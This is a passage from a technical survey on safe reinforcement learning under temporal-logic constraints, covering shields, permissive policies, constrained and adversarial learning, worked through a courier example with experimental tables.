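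Solving the game for the first aim, deleting every action that lowers its value, and then solving what is left for the second aim can produce a policy that fails at the first. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which the first aim is to reach a target and the second is to avoid certain bad states. At a junction, the controller can take a loop that brings it back or a road that reaches the target with probability 1/2. The target on that road is itself a bad state, and if the controller misses it, it avoids the bad states with probability 1/2. The best pair of probabilities is therefore 1/2 for reaching the target and 1/4 for avoidance. Going round the loop once does not lower the chance of reaching the target, so the loop is not deleted. A controller that then maximises avoidance stays in the loop forever and never reaches the target.

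An idle courier makes the same mistake, because a later delivery is still possible after each round of idling. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring the controller to continue until it has either reached a target or lost any chance of reaching one, and only then comparing the probabilities for the second aim. An optimal policy exists in these games because waiting earns no reward, whereas the courier is rewarded for waiting and so can only approach its best return.

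The controller only needs to remember which of its n aims are already decided, so 2ⁿ − 1 memory states are enough. It may do best to pursue a less important aim first if it can still achieve the more important one afterwards. For a fixed number of aims, deciding whether the controller can guarantee given probabilities is in NP ∩ coNP, as it is for a single aim. Chatterjee and colleagues leave parity conditions and rewards as secondary aims to future work, and expect parity to be significantly harder.

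They tested the algorithm on several games, including one in which a robot searches a burning building for a panicking person. The robot's first aim is to save the person and its second is to avoid damage. On a ten-by-ten grid, which gives 400,000 states, the program took 548 seconds, compared with 435 for solving the two aims separately. The original game had an average of 2.52 actions per state. Deleting the actions that reduced the chance of saving the person lowered the average to 1.01, so almost every state had only one action left and the second aim could rarely affect the choice.

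## Restricting the allowed actions before maximising reward

A learner that does not know the rewards has to try actions to discover them, and some of those actions can make the specification unachievable. A two-stage method avoids this by first computing, from a model of the game that omits rewards, which actions keep the specification achievable against every adversary. The learner then maximises reward using only those actions. In the courier game, the first stage removes the short route, where the courier could crash, before the first round.

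### Permissive policies

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) applies the method to games with an adversary but no randomness. The program is given the game and the formula but not the reward, which may reflect a human operator's preferences and which the controller learns only by acting.

The first stage computes a policy that returns a set of allowed actions instead of a single action. Wen and colleagues call such a policy *permissive* if every run it allows satisfies the formula and it allows every run that a memoryless winning policy could produce. It is *maximally permissive* if it also allows every run of every winning policy with memory. The program then deletes all other actions. Any policy in the remaining game satisfies the formula, so the learner only has to maximise reward.

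A permissive policy exists whenever the controller can win. A finite game has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the controller can pick any winning one at the start and remember its choice. Maximally permissive policies exist for safety formulas, because the controller can allow exactly those actions after which it can still win. More generally, they exist if and only if the formula amounts to a safety requirement in the given game.

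No permissive policy for the courier's formula allows every winning behaviour. Once the short route is gone, a courier can idle for any finite number of rounds, then deliver in every later round, and still satisfy the formula. A policy that allows all these runs must allow another idle round after any number of idle rounds, so it also allows idling for ever, which violates the formula. The winning behaviour that a permissive policy excludes may earn more reward than the behaviour it allows.

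Computing a maximally permissive policy for a safety formula can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. It takes linear time if the formula restricts only the first step and each pair of consecutive steps, as "never crash" does.

In the second stage, Wen and colleagues use a variant of minimax Q-learning, which converges to the best worst-case return in the game restricted to the allowed actions. If the permissive policy is maximal, this is the best worst-case return of any winning policy.

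The method was tested with two robots that take turns on a square grid. The adversary's robot must move to a neighbouring cell each turn, while the controller's robot may also stay where it is. The formula forbids collisions, and the controller earns 1 whenever its robot ends a turn diagonally next to the other, with a discount factor of 0.9. On a four-by-four grid, the learned returns settled at 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, the highest possible for starting positions from which the robot needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 moves to reach a diagonal position. On a ten-by-ten grid, the first stage took 300 seconds, and learning took 772 seconds and 15.6 million updates.

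Wen and colleagues then added a liveness requirement that the controller's robot visit two corners infinitely often, provided that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. The controller could follow its old policy for arbitrarily long before heading for a corner, so the achievable return should have been almost the same as before. But this formula has no maximally permissive policy, and the learned returns on the four-by-four grid were all below about 5.5.

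### Shields before and after the learner

Wen and colleagues' method needs a model of the whole game and does not work with neural networks. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, address both problems with a *shield*, a separate component that removes or replaces unsafe actions. They build it from a safety formula and a coarse model of the environment that covers only what matters for safety. The learner can then use any algorithm and represent the environment in any amount of detail.

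One example is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The controller should also save energy, but it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level because the exact relationship is unknown.

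The program combines an automaton for the formula with one for the coarse model to form a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks any change of level that the model allows. The program computes the states from which the controller can stay safe for ever, and the shield allows an action only if it is sure to lead to another such state. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could empty the tank.

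Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the learner. In the first position, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The learner's problem is then an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, provided the learner can also observe the shield's internal state. In the second position, the shield checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it can protect a policy that has already finished training.

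If a shield replaces an action during training, the learner must assign a value to the action it originally chose. Suppose the courier picks the short route and the shield makes it idle. If the learner credits the short route with the reward of 5, it will rate the two actions equally and may keep choosing the short route. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but the courier will crash if someone removes the shield. Penalising the replaced action discourages such choices but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training, with or without the penalty.

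They prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action would lead to a violation of the formula with positive probability, whatever the learner did next. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields in both positions as using the maximally permissive policy of the safety game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives the same reason for computing that policy, namely that it disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

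Even a shield that interferes as little as possible can restrict the courier heavily, because it bans the short route however rarely a push causes a crash. *Probabilistic shields*, which Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2020, allow an action if its risk is small enough. But if the shield accepts a 10 per cent risk in each round of an endless game, the courier may take the short route in every round, and it eventually crashes with probability 1. To keep the total risk within a limit, the shield has to track how much risk the courier has already taken. A total limit of 19 per cent allows exactly two short trips at 10 per cent each, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

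### Forcing a delivery

A safety shield enforces only the safety half of the courier's formula. It allows idling in every round, and a courier that maximises return will idle forever. Computing the winning states more carefully does not help, because idling never takes the courier out of them. The shield has to track how long the courier has gone without a delivery.

The simplest solution is a counter. The shield lets the courier idle for k − 1 rounds and then removes idling until it has made a delivery. This replaces "deliver infinitely often" with the stronger requirement "deliver at least once in every k rounds", which is a safety formula and so has a maximally permissive policy. The courier then does best to idle for as long as it can. It loses one unit of reward in rounds k, 2k, 3k and so on, and the total discounted loss is

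0.9^(k−1) + 0.9^(2k−1) + 0.9^(3k−1) + … = 0.9^(k−1)/(1 − 0.9^k).

For k = 10 the loss is about 0.59, which leaves a return of 49.41. For k = 50 it is about 0.006, which leaves 49.994.

Wen and colleagues used such counters in another version of the robot game. On a three-by-three grid, the controller had to keep returning to either of two corners while avoiding collisions. They first computed a memoryless permissive policy for this requirement, then replaced it with limits on the number of moves between visits.

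| Limit on moves between visits | Highest learned return | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| None (memoryless permissive policy) | 5.74 | 9.9 seconds |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 seconds |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 seconds |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 seconds |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 seconds |

With a limit of k, the returns match 10 − 0.9^k/(1 − 0.9^k), which is what the robot earns if it collects k rewards and then misses one in every k moves. The robot's loss is the courier's loss multiplied by 0.9, because the robot misses its first reward one step later. The memoryless permissive policy earns as much as the formula gives for k = 2, so the robot loses more than 4 of the 10 units it could approach. A longer limit recovers most of this loss, but every value of the counter adds another copy of the game for the learner to explore.

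The loss also depends on when it is measured. At the start, a courier with k = 50 has an expected reward of 49.994, but just before a forced delivery this falls to about 48.99. A courier that delivers at random, with probability 1/50 in each round, has an expected reward of 49.8 whenever it is at the depot, but the gaps between its deliveries have no upper limit.

### Shields that raise the probability of overdue actions

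The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) combines counting with randomisation. It works for every parity condition, and so for every LTL formula. The shield adjusts the action probabilities of a finished randomised policy at each step.

The program first solves the game for a *template*, which lists three kinds of restriction on the controller's actions:

- *Unsafe* actions, which the controller must never take.
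- *Co-live* actions, which it may take only finitely often.
- *Live groups*, each a set of actions from which it must choose infinitely often if it keeps having the opportunity.

The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0. Each time the policy takes a co-live action, the shield lowers that action's future probability by a fixed amount g. Each time the policy could take an action in a live group but doesn't, the shield adds g to the weight of every action in the group. These additions accumulate until the policy takes one of those actions, and then they reset. The shield then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and sets any probability at or below a small threshold to 0. The threshold stops the policy from putting off a live group for ever, even by extraordinary luck.

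In the courier game, the short route is unsafe and the long route forms a live group. Suppose the original policy almost always idles, g is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.001. After n idle rounds, the shield idles again with probability 1/(1 + 0.01n). The courier idles for about 13 rounds on average between deliveries, and never more than 99,900. A smaller g makes deliveries rarer and brings the return closer to 50. The designer can also change g while the policy runs, for example to send a robot to its charger more urgently when its battery is low.

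The shield needs the transition graph, but not the probabilities, the rewards or how the policy was trained. Anand and colleagues prove that, if the controller can win from every state, a small enough g and threshold keep the discounted return within any chosen distance of the original policy's. This holds because a small g barely changes the first few hundred steps, which account for nearly all of the discounted return.

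Average reward requires further conditions, since a change late in the run matters as much as one at the start. For a Büchi condition, it is enough that every state can also reach every other state. For a parity condition, the controller must also be able to get from any state with a losing colour to one with a higher winning colour. If the game has several separate regions that meet these conditions, the shield may steer the policy into a low-reward one, because it has no information about rewards.

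Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. They trained a robot to maximise average reward, then required it to keep visiting certain cells, and ran it for 100,000 steps on each grid. They compared the shield with making the robot's policy more random. Random movement already satisfies the requirement with probability 1 in these grids, because the robot eventually reaches every cell. For a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the required cells much more often than the more random one. Raising g could lift the frequency of visits above the very low maximum that extra randomness could reach, but it reduced reward, especially when the required cells were far from the rewarding ones.

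The template can also be computed for games with an adversary, in time that grows exponentially with the number of colours. But the theorems about reward and the experiments concern MDPs, and the shield corrects a policy only after training.

### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

Wen and Topcu's 2016 algorithm applies the two stages to games with both an adversary and chance, and learns the rewards and transition probabilities during play. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, it needs in advance a formula that has a deterministic Büchi automaton and the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead but not how likely each outcome is. Before any learning, it uses these to compute the states where the controller can win almost surely. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Adversarial Environments With Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), the journal version, gives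 the same guarantee.

Within the winning states, the algorithm builds on R-MAX, an earlier method that encourages exploration through optimism. R-MAX counts how often the learner has seen each action in each state. Until the count reaches a set number m, R-MAX treats the action as leading to the highest possible reward for ever. After that, it uses the observed rewards and frequencies. The learner follows the policy with the best worst-case return in this partly optimistic model. Either the policy earns about what the model predicts, which is close to the best possible, or play soon reaches an action seen fewer than m times. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times, because each action needs only m observations in each state.

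If the highest reward is 10, an untried action in the courier game starts with an estimated return of 100. Suppose m is 50. An R-MAX learner with all three actions would try the short route 50 times, and if the adversary always pushed, its chance of surviving would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Deleting the short route leaves only idling and the long route. The learner then finds that idling earns 5 and the long route earns 4, and it loses at most 50 units of undiscounted reward by trying the long route 50 times.

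This order of work gives different guarantees for the formula and for the reward:

| | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The run never leaves the winning states, so no safety requirement fails and the rest stays achievable | No guarantee at any given step, since the learner may be exploring |
| After training | The learned policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 | The return is within ε of the best that almost-sure winning policies can approach, with a chosen high probability |

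The reward guarantee is PAC, so it can fail if the learner sees unrepresentative samples. Such samples need not stop the policy from satisfying the formula, because the memoryless policies in Wen and Topcu's existence theorem satisfy it almost surely whatever the exact probabilities are, as long as the graph is correct. A courier that slightly misestimates the reward for idling loses some reward but still delivers infinitely often.

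Training itself cannot confirm that the courier delivers infinitely often, since no finite run can.

Bozkurt and colleagues object that the method needs a lot of memory when an action can lead to many different states. For a game with 10,000 states, 10 actions in each and 1,000 possible outcomes per action, it must store a hundred million probabilities, or ten million if only a tenth of the outcomes ever occur. A minimax Q-learning table for the same game has 100,000 entries.

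### When the model is wrong

An error in the transition probabilities affects only reward, but an error in the graph can lead to a violation of the formula. Suppose the graph omits the transition from a push to the wreck. The program then counts the short road as a winning state and leaves the short route available. An optimistic learner tries it and almost certainly crashes during training. If the graph instead includes a crash that can never happen, the policy stays safe but may earn less, because the program bans a route that would have earned 100 instead of 50.

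Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has the same weakness. It guarantees nothing once the environment does something the model excludes. Their construction counts any such behaviour as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the specification when this happens. They use GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a formula requires certain behaviour of the controller if the environment meets stated assumptions. Both the assumptions and the requirements can include rules for consecutive steps and conditions that must recur infinitely often. Such games are solvable in time polynomial in the number of states. Their shield keeps the recurring requirements achievable but does not enforce them, so it would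 let the courier idle for ever.

When a monitor detects that the environment has violated an assumption, the system pauses the learner. A program weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed behaviour, and if the controller can no longer meet its guarantees, the program weakens those too. It then builds a new shield. This works only if the courier can survive the unexpected transition, because the monitor detects it only after it has happened.

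In one test, a controller runs a pump in a mine. The pump must switch on after the water rises and stay off after methane appears, and the original specification assumes that the two never happen together. They sometimes happen together in the test environment, and the original shield then has no allowed action. The repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained neural networks for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs.

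| Controller in the changed environment | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | −672 | 0 |
| Network with the original shield, which lets any action through when none is allowed | −747 | 0 |
| Network with the self-repairing shield | −765 | 1 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 1 |

The self-repairing shield reduced the network's reward by 93 units compared with no shield, while the fixed controller reduced it by 346. Success here means satisfying the repaired specification, which is weaker than the original.

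The other test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to pick up divers without running out of oxygen. Below a certain level, oxygen ran out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The original shield failed in every evaluation. The self-repairing shield always kept the submarine supplied by dropping some requirements to reach divers who were now too far away. Its average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen rule from the start. Two methods that constrained the policy during training, without overriding its actions, also kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but they scored 20 and 22.

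## Putting the specification into the training objective

The two-stage methods need a transition graph to work out which actions to allow. Designers rarely have one for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, or for a car in traffic. Without one, the learner has to find out from the same experience how to satisfy the formula and how to earn reward, so its training objective must include both. Unlike a shield, this objective does not prevent violations during training, because it discourages them only after some have occurred.

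### How a multiplier prices violations

A common starting point is to maximise the expected return R while keeping an expected cost C at or below a limit d. The *Lagrangian* combines the two in a single score,

R − λ(C − d),

where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. Training alternates between two updates. The learner first improves its policy for the reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step. It then adjusts the price,

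λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose the courier must satisfy its formula with probability at least 0.95 against an adversary that always pushes. Let C be the probability of a violation, so its limit d is 0.05. A short trip in the first round adds 0.5 to the return and 0.1 to C, so the gain and the penalty cancel when the penalty weight on C is 5. Just below 5, the courier takes one short trip, C is 0.1, and the weight rises. Above 5, the courier plays safe, C is 0, and the weight falls. The weight therefore hovers around 5 while the courier switches between two policies, neither of which has C = 0.05. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives C = 0.05 and a return of 50.25, the highest that the limit allows. The designer should therefore keep a mixture of the policies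 from training, not just the last one.

For any nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the highest achievable score is at least as high as the best return within the limit. *Strong duality* means the two are equal at the right multiplier. In the example, both policies score 50.25 with a multiplier of 5. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves strong duality for a single-agent problem. It also gives an upper bound on the right multiplier, so the search can stay within a fixed range.

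### Expected cost and the probability of a violation

Most constrained learning methods limit an expected discounted sum of costs, which can be very different from the probability of violating a formula. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1. A courier that idles for 50 rounds and then always takes the short route will eventually crash with probability 1. Its expected discounted cost is only 0.003 because every crash happens late, so a limit of 0.01 would allow this policy.

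Without discounting, the expected number of violations is at least the probability of any violation, so limiting the number also limits the probability. This limit can be far too strict. A policy that causes 50 collisions in one run out of 100 and none in the others has an expected number of 0.5 but a violation probability of 0.01. "Deliver infinitely often" is harder to enforce with per-step penalties because no single step violates it. Penalising every round without a delivery also penalises slow couriers that satisfy the requirement.

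*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) limits the probability directly. In the MDPs it studies, the controller maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting another set infinitely often with probability at least q. In one example, an agent can wait or leave, and leaving leads to a goal or a trap with equal probability. If the agent may enter the trap with probability at most 0.1, it should leave with a total probability of 0.2. Like the courier with its short trips, the agent cannot do this without memory, but a weighted coin toss at the start solves the problem. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the requirement can be met, a single toss to choose between two memoryless randomised policies is enough for an optimal policy. Their problem has no separate reward.

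### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) look for the lowest-cost policy among those most likely to satisfy the specification.

To show how costs alone can mislead, they use the example of a packet that must always stay safe on its way between two computers. On one route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the other, the hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. Only the second route can satisfy the formula. But reading the packet takes only a moment, so it doesn't affect the long-run average cost. To give the second route a lower average cost, the designer would have to assign a higher cost to a delivered packet than to a stolen one.

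The objective is to minimise J + λg, where J is the expected cost until the run settles into its long-run behaviour and g is the average cost per step after that. Both count only runs that satisfy the formula, and λ here sets the balance between the two costs. The algorithm works on the product of the MDP and a limit-deterministic automaton:

1. It samples every action in every state until it knows which next states are possible. It then finds the sets of states in which the controller can stay for ever while revisiting an accepting state.
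2. In each set, it computes the policy with the lowest average cost and gives every other allowed action a tiny probability, so that accepting states keep recurring.
3. It finds the cheapest way to reach these sets, with a large charge for failing to reach any of them.

The algorithm requires a simulator that can try any action in any state, a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and costs above 0. Under these conditions, the policy it learns is close to optimal in both satisfaction probability and cost, with a probability the user chooses in advance. The main term in the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error in satisfaction probability.

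In a test based on Pac-Man, the agent had to collect food on a five-by-eight grid and always avoid a ghost. The algorithm found a good policy after about 11 samples for each state-action pair, whereas the theory required about 350 for the first step alone. The ghost chased the agent with probability 0.4 and otherwise moved at random, so it was part of an MDP and could not adapt to the agent's policy. Replacing the ghost with an adversary would also require changing the method, because it splits the task into reaching a winning set and staying there, which can give the wrong value in a game.

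The policy that minimizes cost can also be extremely slow. A robot that had to keep walking between an office and a coffee room mostly stood still and occasionally took a random step, so a round trip could take exponential time. When Voloshin and colleagues added a limit of five steps per leg to the formula, the robot completed a round trip every ten steps.

### Rewarding progress round accepting cycles

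Sampling every action in every state is impossible when the states are continuous. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, train neural networks to maximise

R + λV,

where V is the return from visits to accepting states under eventual discounting. They prove that a policy that maximises this sum also maximises V if

λ > (r_max − r_min)/(ε(1 − γ)).

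Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and ε is a gap in V between the best policies and all others.

For the courier's three constant policies, with a discount factor of 0.99 per delivery, V is 100 for the long route, about 9 for the short route and 0 for idling. The gap is about 91, so any λ above about 1.1 is enough. If the courier may randomise, the gap disappears, because a courier that takes the short route rarely enough can bring V as close to 100 as it likes and still be certain to crash eventually. The theorem then gives no safe value of λ, and Shah and colleagues tune λ by experiment.

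Sparse reward is a second difficulty. In the FlatWorld environment, an agent has to keep visiting red, yellow and green regions while avoiding blue, and it earns ordinary reward in small purple regions. A learner that finds the purple regions first may never discover the reward for visiting all three colours.

*Cycle experience replay*, or CyclER, rewards partial progress. Before training, a program lists the paths through the automaton from its start to an accepting state, and the cycles from one accepting visit to the next, leaving out detours. Each new transition along a path of length n earns 1/n, at most once between accepting visits, so an agent cannot collect reward forever by repeating one step of the task. After the run, the program uses whichever path gives the highest total. Suppose an agent visits red and then green before time runs out. The path "red, then yellow and green together"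 gives it 1/2, while "red, then green, then yellow" gives 2/3, so the program uses the second.

Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, maximising the new objective still gives a near-optimal satisfaction probability. They tested it in FlatWorld and with two simulated robots. For the robots, the reward also measured how far the agent had moved towards its next target. The table gives average visits to accepting states per run, followed by ordinary reward.

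| Training reward | FlatWorld | Coloured zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER plus ordinary reward | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| Accepting visits plus ordinary reward | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| Accepting visits only | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |

Without the partial rewards, the learner ignored the formula whenever ordinary reward was available. Removing ordinary reward helped only a little, so competition from it was not the only problem. In FlatWorld, CyclER trained without ordinary reward made 2.2 accepting visits and collected a reward of 27.4. Including ordinary reward in training raised the reward collected by about two thirds, with slightly fewer accepting visits.

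The weight λ had an abrupt effect. At 100 and 200, the FlatWorld agent made no accepting visits and earned rewards of 62.7 and 69.6, respectively. At 300, it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and raising λ to 400 changed little. No environment contained an adversary, and the moving obstacles in the buttons task followed fixed circles.

### Learning safety separately from progress

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) train one function for progress and another for safety. Their program first divides the automaton's transitions into two groups. Those that lead to states from which acceptance is impossible define what the agent must avoid at each stage, and the rest define its next subgoals. What counts as unsafe can therefore change during the task.

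The progress function Qʳ estimates the discounted reward for being in an accepting state. The safety function Qᶜ estimates the lowest safety score c that the agent will receive from now on, where a negative score means a violation. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ above 0. The target for updating Qᶜ is

β min{c, Qᶜ(s′, a′)} + (1 − β)c,

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and β approaches 1 during training. Taking the minimum means that one future violation is enough to make an action unsafe, so the learner does not have to predict how many there will be.

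The method also uses *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a place the agent reached by mistake as if it were the goal. Manganaris and colleagues prove convergence for finite MDPs if the learner updates safety fastest, progress more slowly and β slowest. The task must have a deterministic Büchi automaton. All reward comes from the specification, so the method cannot account for the courier's pay.

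The experiments used a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five million training steps and five repetitions. One task was to keep visiting two subgoals in turn while avoiding an obstacle. The robots completed at least one loop without a violation in 62.5, 82.5 and 77.5 per cent of runs respectively, compared with 0 for two earlier methods. When the task was to visit two subgoals in any order, one of the earlier methods did about as well with the point mass and the quadcopter. On the tasks with obstacles, replacing the minimum with the usual sum of costs reduced average success from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent. None of the experiments included an adversary.

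A limit on the expected minimum rules out violations when outcomes are certain, but it can allow them when chance plays a part. For example, suppose safe runs score 1 and crashes score −1. A courier that takes one short trip and then plays safe crashes with probability 0.1, but its expected minimum is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above the limit of 0.

### Costs from automaton monitors

PPO-LTL, the method in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses summed costs and multipliers. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A separate automaton monitors each rule and issues a cost when it detects a violation, with larger costs for more serious rules. If the agent must reach a goal, the cost continues until it does. *ILCL* (2025) handles late verdicts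 differently, by spreading a whole run's violation over its individual steps.

PPO-LTL maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected discounted cost, and updates its multipliers by the rule above. A convergence theorem for smooth objectives, which allows noisy and biased gradient estimates, bounds how far the policy and multiplier are, on average, from values that further updates would leave unchanged. But the theorem does not guarantee that the final policy meets its limit, because the bound for the multiplier includes a term that is as large as the biggest possible gap between cost and limit and does not shrink with more training.

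In the driving simulator CARLA, Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times for 100,000 steps.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 |
| PPO with a multiplier but no LTL | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 |

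PPO-LTL had lower collision rates, but the spreads are about as large as the differences, and three runs is a small sample. The stricter version ended with a cost of 0.25, more than ten times its limit. The looser version met its limit with a cost of 0.08, but by then its multiplier had fallen to almost 0, so violations carried hardly any penalty. In a simpler navigation task, the two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls in 4.3 and 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent for plain PPO. The monitors added about 1 per cent to training time in CARLA. The tests did not include an adversary.

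### Two worst cases instead of one

When an adversary is present, the controller needs a high return against the opponent that most reduces reward, and it must meet the constraint against the opponent that most threatens it. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, write this as

maximise min R subject to min U ≥ b,

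where each "min" ranges over all adversary policies and U is the expected total of a second quantity, called utility. The two minima may come from different adversaries.

In the courier game as defined so far, pushing reduces both the return and the satisfaction probability. Suppose the adversary has one more move, which lets the courier pass but cuts the payment for the short route to 5.2. The courier could take one short trip and then play safe for a return of about 50.

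| Adversary's move | Return | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Let the courier pass | 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 | 1 |
| Push | 10 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5 | 0.9 |
| Cut the payment | 5.2 + 0.9 × 50 = 50.2 | 1 |

The worst return is 50.2 and the worst satisfaction probability is 0.9, but no single move produces both.

The usual reduction to one weighted objective therefore fails. With a weight of 4 on satisfaction, safe play scores 50 + 4 = 54. The trip's worst-case reward and worst-case satisfaction combine to 50.2 + 4 × 0.9 = 53.8, so the courier should play safe. But a standard learner trains against one adversary that minimises the weighted sum. That adversary pushes, which gives 54.1, rather than cutting the payment, which gives 54.2. The learner therefore scores the trip at 54.1 instead of 53.8 and wrongly chooses it over safe play. It makes the same mistake at every weight between 2 and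 5.

A similar problem arises when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the controller prepares for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) finds that strong duality generally fails in this setting, although an earlier method assumed it. Some researchers have restored strong duality by restricting the policies that the controller may use.

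Ganguly and colleagues replace the multiplier with a *rectified penalty*. The controller maximises

min [R − λ max(0, b − U)],

with a large fixed λ. If a policy meets the limit against every adversary, the penalty is always 0, so the adversary can only attack the return. Taking U to be the satisfaction probability and b = 0.9, the courier's trip scores 50.2, its true worst-case return, and correctly beats safe play. With b = 0.95 and λ = 100, a push reduces the score to 50.5 − 5 = 45.5, and safe play wins.

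Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns how the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. It keeps an estimate with error margins and repeats three steps in each episode:

1. It chooses the controller's policy with the best worst-case score under the most favourable dynamics within the margins. This optimism encourages exploration.
2. It chooses the adversary policy that does most damage to that policy under the least favourable dynamics.
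3. It plays the two policies against each other and updates the model.

The algorithm has to control the adversary during training, so it needs a simulator.

*Regret* is the total shortfall in worst-case return compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. Total violation adds up the amounts by which U falls below b, and good episodes cannot offset bad ones. With high probability, after T episodes of H steps,

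regret = O((L_r + λL_u) βᴴ Cᴴ H^1.5 √(TΓ))

violation = O(L_u βᴴ Cᴴ (1 + α) H^1.5 √(TΓ)).

L_r and L_u measure how sharply reward and utility can change between nearby states, and C does the same for the dynamics and policies. β sets the width of the error margins, and Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. The theorem assumes that the margins contain the true dynamics.

Ganguly and colleagues set λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2, so both bounds grow faster than the √T they appear to have. The factor λ raises the growth of the regret bound to T^(1/2+κ). The term α includes an allowance proportional to 1/λ in every episode, which adds up to T^(1−κ). If β and Γ stay roughly constant, κ = 1/4 gives the best balance, with both totals growing as T^(3/4). Halving the average regret and violation per episode then takes 16 times as many episodes. Long episodes are a greater obstacle, because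 the factor Cᴴ alone is about a million when C = 2 and H = 20.

The violation bound also covers only violations against the adversary that the algorithm plays. Suppose b = 0.901 and λ = 100 in the courier game. Pushing gives 50.5 − 0.1 = 50.4 and cutting the payment gives 50.2, so the adversary cuts the payment. The recorded satisfaction probability is 1, although a push would reduce it to 0.9, below the limit.

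Unlike the LTL methods above, RHC-UCRL was tested against an adversary. In one experiment, the controller balanced a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbed their velocities. The reward approached 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and the cost (the cart's distance from the centre) stayed below its limit of 30. Without the constraint, the same method received slightly less reward and exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000. In the other experiment, with a pendulum, the unconstrained version received more reward but stayed in the unsafe range. Ganguly and colleagues chose λ by hand and did not include a standard multiplier method, so the experiments do not show how much the rectified penalty helped.

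RHC-UCRL constrains an expected utility rather than an LTL formula. For a task with a fixed deadline, a designer could run an automaton alongside the system and assign a utility of 1 at the end if the run satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise, which would make U the probability of satisfying the formula. But the proof requires utility to change gradually with the state, and an automaton's output changes abruptly when a robot crosses the edge of a forbidden region.

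## What finite experience can and cannot guarantee

Minimax Q-learning converges to the best worst-case return if it learns indefinitely, whereas Wen and Topcu's two-stage algorithm needs only a bounded number of samples. Bozkurt and colleagues computed the exact worst-case success probability of the policies they trained on grids, but for the robot arm they could only count successful episodes.

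| Claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the limit | With unlimited experience, the policy becomes optimal with probability 1 | How good the policy is at any given moment |
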